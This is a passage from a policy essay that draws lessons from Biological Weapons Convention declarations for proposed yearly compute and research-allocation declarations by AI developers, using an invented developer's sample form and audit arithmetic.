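CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions, though the United States objected too. Poorer countries have a reason to treat the report as a package, because if they accepted stricter reporting first, they would lose their best means of getting help with peaceful biology.

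As of December 5, 2026, the outcome was still open. The group's last session was scheduled for December 7 to 11, and its recommendations would go to a review conference in 2027. Bencini had warned in August that without an agreement the process might collapse and return members to where they were in 2021. Some delegates were wondering whether a different forum might serve better. CBW Events considers the Geneva Protocol of 1925 an obvious choice, partly because it contains no promise of technical cooperation to argue over.

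### What each proposal could fix

| Proposal | States that send nothing | False or incomplete returns | Ambiguous purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, assistance and partial returns | Helps where the obstacle is a lack of staff | Corrects honest mistakes | No help |
| A legal duty to declare | Helps if silence has a cost | Makes a lie a breach of the law, but doesn't reveal it | No help |
| Revised forms | Could help or harm, depending on length | Makes it harder to mislead by omission | Helps a little |
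| Questions to the declaring state | Little help | Can expose contradictions | Helps if the answers can be checked |
| Voluntary visits | No help | Check only states that volunteer | Help for those states |
| Random visits to declared sites | No help | Check those sites | Help, but rarely settle the matter |
| Investigations of any site | No help | Can reach undeclared work, given a reason to look | Help, but rarely settle the matter |

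Assistance is the best remedy for missing returns if Bhutan is right about the cause. A legal duty would add pressure on governments that have the staff to file returns but don't bother. The 2001 protocol would have gone further by taking some rights away from members that failed to declare. But a penalty might lead a poor country with no high-security laboratories to submit a hastily completed form with little useful information for other states.

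More returns, better forms and a faster platform don't solve the problem of false returns, because a state that files one wants it to be believed. Somebody has to compare the return with evidence the state doesn't control, and then be able to visit a place the return didn't mention. Of the proposals considered since 1991, only investigations combined with outside information would do both. Random visits would still be worth having, because a state that hid weapons work behind a false description of a declared laboratory would risk being found out.

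No proposal fully resolves doubts about whether research is defensive. Visitors can look for things that are hard to reconcile with defence, such as an explosive test chamber or far more of an organism than the stated research needs. At the small American germ factory in Nevada, they would have had to rely instead on interviews, plans and budgets, which reveal what a defence ministry most wants to keep secret.

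The declaration recommendations that delegates provisionally accepted in 2026 therefore mostly address missing returns and honest errors. The delegates left false returns and unclear purposes to the proposed verification group. Under the October 2025 draft, that group would normally report to the review conference after next, in 2032.

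## Which parts of the Convention's experience apply to AI developers

AI developers could file yearly declarations much like those that states file under the BWC. Some problems that have weakened these declarations would be smaller for companies, and a few would be worse.

| | States under the BWC | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of declarers | 189 members, of which 113 submitted a return in 2024 | Five very large developers, and some smaller ones |
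| What they measure | Floor area, staff, money | Chip-hours, staff, money |
| Ambiguity of purpose | Defensive research can resemble weapons work, which the treaty bans | Safety research can advance capabilities, which is legal |
| Secrets at stake | Gaps in a country's defences, some industrial secrets | Methods and plans that competitors could use |
| Access for inspectors | Only if the state invites them | By contract, or by law if a legislature requires it |
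| Penalties | None for a missing or false return | None for silence, but fines and lawsuits for some false statements |
| Speed of change | Forms last revised in 2011 | New kinds of research within months |

### Where companies are easier to check

A state with a biological weapons programme has to hide the whole programme. An AI developer doesn't need to hide that it does capabilities research, which is legal and which its investors expect. It may want to exaggerate the share of its research that goes to safety, but it doesn't need to disguise what entire buildings are for. If the law capped capabilities research, a developer would need to hide any work above the cap.

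Chips are also easier to count than bacteria. A small omission from a state's return can matter enormously because bacteria multiply, whereas a few thousand hidden chips don't grow in number. The United Nations considers it possible to verify the amount and allocation of compute now or in the near future. That seems right for the amount and for broad uses such as serving customers, but too optimistic if "allocation" includes the purpose of the research.

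Outside companies also hold many of the relevant records. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and cloud providers bill them for the rest. When a secret weapons laboratory uses its own equipment, no outside company has billing records of that use.

With so few developers to cover, a small office could study every declaration closely. If the four staff of the BWC's support unit spent all their time reading the 113 returns from 2024, they would have about eight working days for each. Ten analysts reading declarations from the five developers that Epoch AI tracks would have about 440 working days for each. But each absence would also matter more. If OpenAI alone refused to take part, the declarations would leave out 28 percent of the five companies' combined compute, by Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025.

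### Where companies are harder to check

The equipment in a biological laboratory gives some indication of the work done there, as the explosive test chamber in the Soviet Union did. AI researchers use the same chips, software and models for safety and capabilities research, often on the same day, so a visitor to a data centre would learn almost nothing from the machines about which kind of research they were used for.

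The categories would also go out of date faster. BWC members have managed with forms designed mostly in 1991 because floor area and staff numbers still mean what they meant then, even if they reveal less. A developer's form from 2023 might not have covered AI agents that start their own experiments. If developers revised their form every five years, as the BWC's working group has proposed for the BWC forms, much of it would be obsolete before the first review. But if they changed the definitions every year, nobody could tell whether a rising safety share came from more safety research or a looser definition.

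Even careful drafting leaves ambiguities. CBW Events reports that in August 2026, BWC delegates had to work out whether a 2011 request for information "biannually" meant twice a year or every two years. They found that only the English text was ambiguous. "Safety research" is far vaguer than "biannually", and the companies filling in the form would benefit from the vagueness.

Competition between developers is probably the biggest difficulty. France gains little from knowing that a German institute has 67 square metres of level 3 laboratories, but a developer that learned how much compute a rival used for a particular training method could copy the method or change its own plans. A yearly form would help a little because the information would be several months old when competitors saw it. Publishing rounded totals and giving the details only to an auditor would help more.

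### Practices worth copying

The most useful thing for AI developers to copy is a yearly form with fixed questions and a fixed deadline. According to the United Nations, 39 states met the BWC's April deadline in 2020 and 67 did in 2025. Many were still late, but everyone could see which ones. A developer that publishes figures when it likes can wait for a week when they look good, and nobody can say that they are overdue. The yearly form could supplement the two-weekly compute disclosures that Larsen and Dean want by covering matters that change more slowly, such as staff, sites and definitions.

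The form should ask for named facilities and projects so that other people can check the answers. An electricity company knows how much power a particular data centre used, but not whether a figure for "our research compute" is accurate. Employees who couldn't judge a company-wide percentage may know that a project on the safety list was really part of the next product.

Developers should make the main figures public. Most BWC returns are available only to other member governments, which shuts out the independent researchers most likely to study them. Restricting access is easier to justify for project details, since a developer's rivals would read those closely. A developer could publish the main figures on one page and give an auditor the project details in a much longer annex.

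Someone also has to be paid to read the declarations. South Africa's apartheid government ran a secret programme, Project Coast, whose biological work included offensive research. Although the details became public, South Africa's declarations did not list an offensive programme, and other members seem not to have commented on the omission. An analyst comparing the declarations with published history would have noticed it quickly.

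BWC members have disagreed over even modest steps in this direction. At the August 2025 meeting, Switzerland wanted the support unit to report on the substance of the returns as well as their number. Iran asked where the unit would get its information and objected to its using open sources. A national office reading AI declarations should have explicit permission to use job advertisements, power records and anything else it can find. It should also have steady funding. The support unit's chief warned at the same meeting that recent progress depended largely on voluntary contributions and could be reversed if they stopped. Ten analysts at $300,000 each would cost $3 million a year, less than Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in an average hour in the third quarter of 2026. A small fee on developers would cover it.

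The office would need a procedure for asking questions, which the BWC lacks for its returns. It could send questions in writing, allow 30 days for an answer, and publish a list of any left unanswered. Shearer and colleagues recorded a fear that questions would discourage states from taking part, but that doesn't apply to a developer with a legal duty to declare.

Peer visits would need more adaptation. When French officials showed foreign experts how France carries out the treaty, the visitors could learn from it without becoming better competitors. If OpenAI's engineers inspected Anthropic's experiments, they might learn things worth billions of dollars, and regulators might worry about collusion. Researchers from universities, nonprofits and government institutes would be better visitors, and the evaluators whom Amodei wants to embed in companies could do much of the inspecting. Russia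 declined to join the visit to Georgia's Lugar Center, which suggests that visits should include some sceptics, so a developer might let its critics choose one of the visitors.

### Sovereignty and consensus

A state can refuse to let anyone audit its BWC declarations, and no court will order it to open its laboratories. Members originally described these declarations as "politically binding", not legally binding. A legislature can, however, require a company to keep records, admit an auditor and answer questions, and a court can enforce those requirements. AI developers would therefore have little justification for copying the BWC's reliance on voluntary visits, except as a temporary measure until a law is in place.

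Military contracts could bring back some government secrecy. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points to partnerships between defence contractors and prominent AI companies. If part of a developer's research is classified, an ordinary auditor may be unable to see it. The declaration should at least give the total compute used for classified work, so that readers know how much is hidden. A government could refuse to allow even that. American law also can't compel a Chinese developer that does no business in the United States to make a declaration.

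The other feature to avoid is a procedure that depends on the goodwill of nearly 190 governments. The United Nations' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that 119 delegations came to Geneva in December 2025 for a three-day meeting. They could not agree on a programme of work or on their rules of procedure, and they adopted their report on the first day. By contrast, a state legislature can pass a disclosure law by majority vote even if every company it covers objects.

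Five companies could also agree among themselves, which would be quicker than waiting for a law. But a voluntary agreement would share one of the BWC's weaknesses. Any company that disliked a proposed question could threaten to leave, and the others might weaken the form to keep that company in.

### A one-page declaration

The biodefence form in the United Nations' *Revised forms for the submission of the Confidence-Building Measures* is a reasonable starting point for AI developers. In the adapted form below, developers report the chips at each site instead of the floor area at each safety level. They also report compute for each purpose instead of funding for research, development and testing, because readers could learn little from Germany's funding figures about why it was doing the work.

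A state that uses a laboratory for several purposes reports only the biodefence portion. If AI developers reported only the compute they use for safety, readers would have no total to compare it with, so developers have to declare all their compute.

States with no biodefence programme have to submit a "null report", and that rule is worth keeping for AI developers. A developer that did no safety research would then have to report zero, which it might find more embarrassing than not reporting at all.

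Here Larkfield AI, an invented developer, declares its work for 2026. "Hours" are H100-equivalent hours.

| Question | Larkfield's answer | What an auditor could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Total compute | 500,000 H100 equivalents on average, or 4.38 billion hours | Nearly all, from bills, suppliers' records and visits |
| 2. Sites | Own data centre in Ohio: 150,000. Rented in Texas: 250,000. Rented in Norway: 90,000. Smaller contracts: 10,000 | These sites. Finding others requires a search |
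| 3. Uses of compute | Research 50%, customers 40%, monitoring and misuse checks 4%, idle 6% | Most of it, from logs, providers' records and the chips' counters |
| 4. Research compute by purpose | Capabilities 80%, mixed 13%, narrow safety 7% | The arithmetic, and a sample of the labels |
| 5. Safety projects | Detecting hidden goals: 62 million hours. Overseeing teams of agents: 41 million. 27 others: 50 million | The hours. The purpose rests partly on trust |
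| 6. Mixed projects | Interpretability tools: 120 million hours. Tests of reasoning: 95 million. 15 others: 70 million | The same |
| 7. Compute for safety teams | Requested 230 million hours, received 153 million | Both, from budget records. Whether the teams asked for what they needed rests on trust |
| 8. Research staff | Capabilities 900, mixed 190, narrow safety 110 | The total, from the payroll. The split depends on what staff report |
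| 9. Research spending | Compute $4.4 billion, staff $0.9 billion, outside work $0.4 billion | Nearly all, from the accounts |
| 10. Outside work | Data and tests from 14 firms, which estimate that they used 40 million hours | The payments. The hours rest on the suppliers' word |
| 11. Reporting lines | Head of safety reports to the chief executive and can appeal to the board | The formal rules. Real influence rests on trust |
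| 12. Publications | 38 papers. Safety results within six months, capabilities results case by case | The list. What the company withheld is harder to establish |
| 13. Changed definitions | Training of monitoring models moved from safety to mixed. Under the old rule, safety would be 8% | All of it, by recalculating |
| 14. Chief executive's statement | "We know of no other compute used for our research" | Only by searching for a contradiction |

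Several answers can be checked against one another. Half of Larkfield's compute is 2.19 billion hours, and the company spent $4.4 billion on research compute, or about $2.01 an hour. If it had left a fifth of those hours out of the declaration but kept their cost in its accounts, the price would be about $2.51 an hour. An auditor who knew what Larkfield paid its providers would notice the difference. Germany's biodefence figures were also consistent with one another, but readers of its return had no bills to compare them with.

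In line 4, Larkfield's safety share ranges from 7 percent, counting only narrow safety work, to 20 percent, counting all the mixed work as well. Doubtful projects go into the mixed group, which fits Westover and Sheffield's cautious approach.

Mislabeled projects could distort Larkfield's safety share more than a moderate number of hidden chips. Suppose an auditor decides that the project on overseeing teams of agents was mostly ordinary product development. Moving its 41 million hours out of narrow safety reduces the safety share from 7 to 5.1 percent. Suppose instead that the labels are right but Larkfield secretly ran capabilities experiments on another 20,000 H100 equivalents all year. At $2 per H100-equivalent hour, this would cost about $350 million but reduce the safety share only to 6.5 percent. Omissions were the main fault of the Soviet returns, but an auditor at Larkfield should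 probably spend more time asking researchers what their declared projects were for than looking for hidden chips.

Line 7 is informative even if the labels remain unsettled. Larkfield's safety teams received two thirds of what they asked for, so their share isn't small just because safety research needs few chips. The next question is whether the capabilities teams were also refused a third of what they asked for.

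The last line depends most on trust. Larsen and Dean warn that people inside a company may conspire without the leadership's knowledge, so an honest chief executive could sign a false statement. The words "we know of" protect that executive, but they also give a dishonest one a reason not to ask. A stricter form would require the chief executive to describe the search the company carried out beforehand.

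### Earlier proposals for AI

Researchers have been adapting confidence-building measures to AI for several years, though mostly to prevent misunderstandings between states. In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop with people from AI companies, governments, universities and civil society. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, describe what the participants proposed:

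- hotlines for use in a crisis
- sharing information about incidents
- published documents on models and systems, including their limitations and test results
- watermarks and other ways to trace AI-generated content
- joint exercises and joint attempts to find a model's weaknesses
- sharing datasets and evaluations

None of these would show outsiders how a developer divides its research. The published documents, usually called system cards, come closest, but they describe a finished model and can omit the thousands of experiments behind it.

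Shoker and colleagues favour voluntary measures because a small group can agree on them quickly, change them as the technology changes, and later turn them into formal rules. They also acknowledge that voluntary measures are easier to discard than formal rules. OpenAI, for example, did not keep a voluntary commitment to its alignment team.

Participants discussing the proposal for sharing incidents couldn't say which behaviour would count as an incident, much as BWC members have no common standard for what counts as an unusual outbreak. They also asked why companies would take part, and how to ensure accurate reports without exposing trade secrets. Other industries have used trusted third parties and security audits, and developers would need something similar to disclose how they split their research effort.

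In the workshop report, Shoker and colleagues treat research on safety and on performance as separate streams, so that companies could cooperate on safety while keeping their performance research private. That assumption now looks weaker. It works for some evaluations, but less well for interpretability tools that help both a safety team and a training team. A developer could also use the supposed separation to avoid declaring mixed work at all.

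Later proposals give governments a larger role. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* discusses measures to make military AI research more transparent among the leading AI countries, and suggests that it may be too early for arms control. It also notes that private companies are driving AI development, whereas governments led nuclear weapons development. Exchanging information would therefore be of limited use to governments unless each first obtained reliable information from its own companies.

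*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) considers what the British and American AI safety institutes, both government bodies, should tell their counterparts abroad. The institutes have better access to frontier developers than most other countries do. Sharing some of what they learn could show that they take their responsibility seriously and make other countries more willing to cooperate later. The institutes could also share a summary of audited declarations with countries that have no frontier developer.

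*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out a sequence in which two countries first disclose information to each other voluntarily. Their standard reporting formats then become templates for other countries, and finally commitments and verified limits replace voluntary disclosure. BWC members have had standard forms since 1987 and still haven't reached the last step. Anyone who proposes starting with voluntary declarations should therefore explain what would make companies or governments go further.

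### The danger of false assurance

Critics can object that a weak declaration is worse than none, because an official form with precise numbers may lead people to relax. Shoker and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that outsiders often can't check a system card and that, in international security, an adversary may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what its models can do. They recommend backing the cards with joint testing.

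Their own report lists the BWC among treaties with third-party verification, which the BWC doesn't have. This may be a slip, but if specialists can believe the treaty is verified, a busy legislator could easily assume that a developer's declaration has been audited.

How much an unaudited declaration should reassure anyone depends on how many dishonest developers would also file one. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that a developer is honest, and that 90 percent of honest developers and 80 percent of dishonest ones would submit the form. After seeing the form, the reader should put the chance of honesty at

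(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 53 percent

If an auditor also approved the declaration, and such auditors approve 95 percent of honest declarations and 25 percent of dishonest ones, the chance that the declaration is honest would rise from 53 to 81 percent. False assurance means treating a declaration as 81 percent likely to be honest when the chance is 53 percent.

The BioWeapons Prevention Project replies that nobody can assess compliance without information about what the parties are doing. Even a false declaration can help, because it gives employees, suppliers and rivals a specific statement to contradict. A data centre in Nevada proves nothing if Larkfield has never disclosed its sites, but if the data centre is missing from a published list, the company has to explain the omission and may have broken the law.

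That reply is much stronger when somebody is looking for contradictions and the company would suffer if they found one. In August 2026, BWC delegates discussed requiring scientific advisers to declare conflicts of interest, and some worried that this would be "toothless" without sanctions. CBW Events answered that an adviser who made a false declaration might lose future appointments and funding. An individual expert has good reason to fear that, but a frontier developer with hundreds of millions of users might easily survive the embarrassment, so it needs to face legal penalties as well.

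A second worry is that declarations will take the place of stronger measures. Members of the BWC have exchanged forms for almost 40 years without agreeing on verification, but the forms don't seem to be the reason, since the United States rejected the 2001 protocol on other grounds. Switzerland argued in 2025 that better declarations and progress towards verification reinforce each other, and that some existing forms might later become legally binding.

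AI companies have a more direct motive to use declarations as a substitute for audits, because they could cite a voluntary form when lobbying against a mandatory audit. A legislature could make this harder by accepting unaudited declarations for only the first year or two. Until then, each published declaration should keep the third column of Larkfield's form, so that anyone who quotes the 7 percent can see that the auditor has checked only a sample of the labels it is based on.
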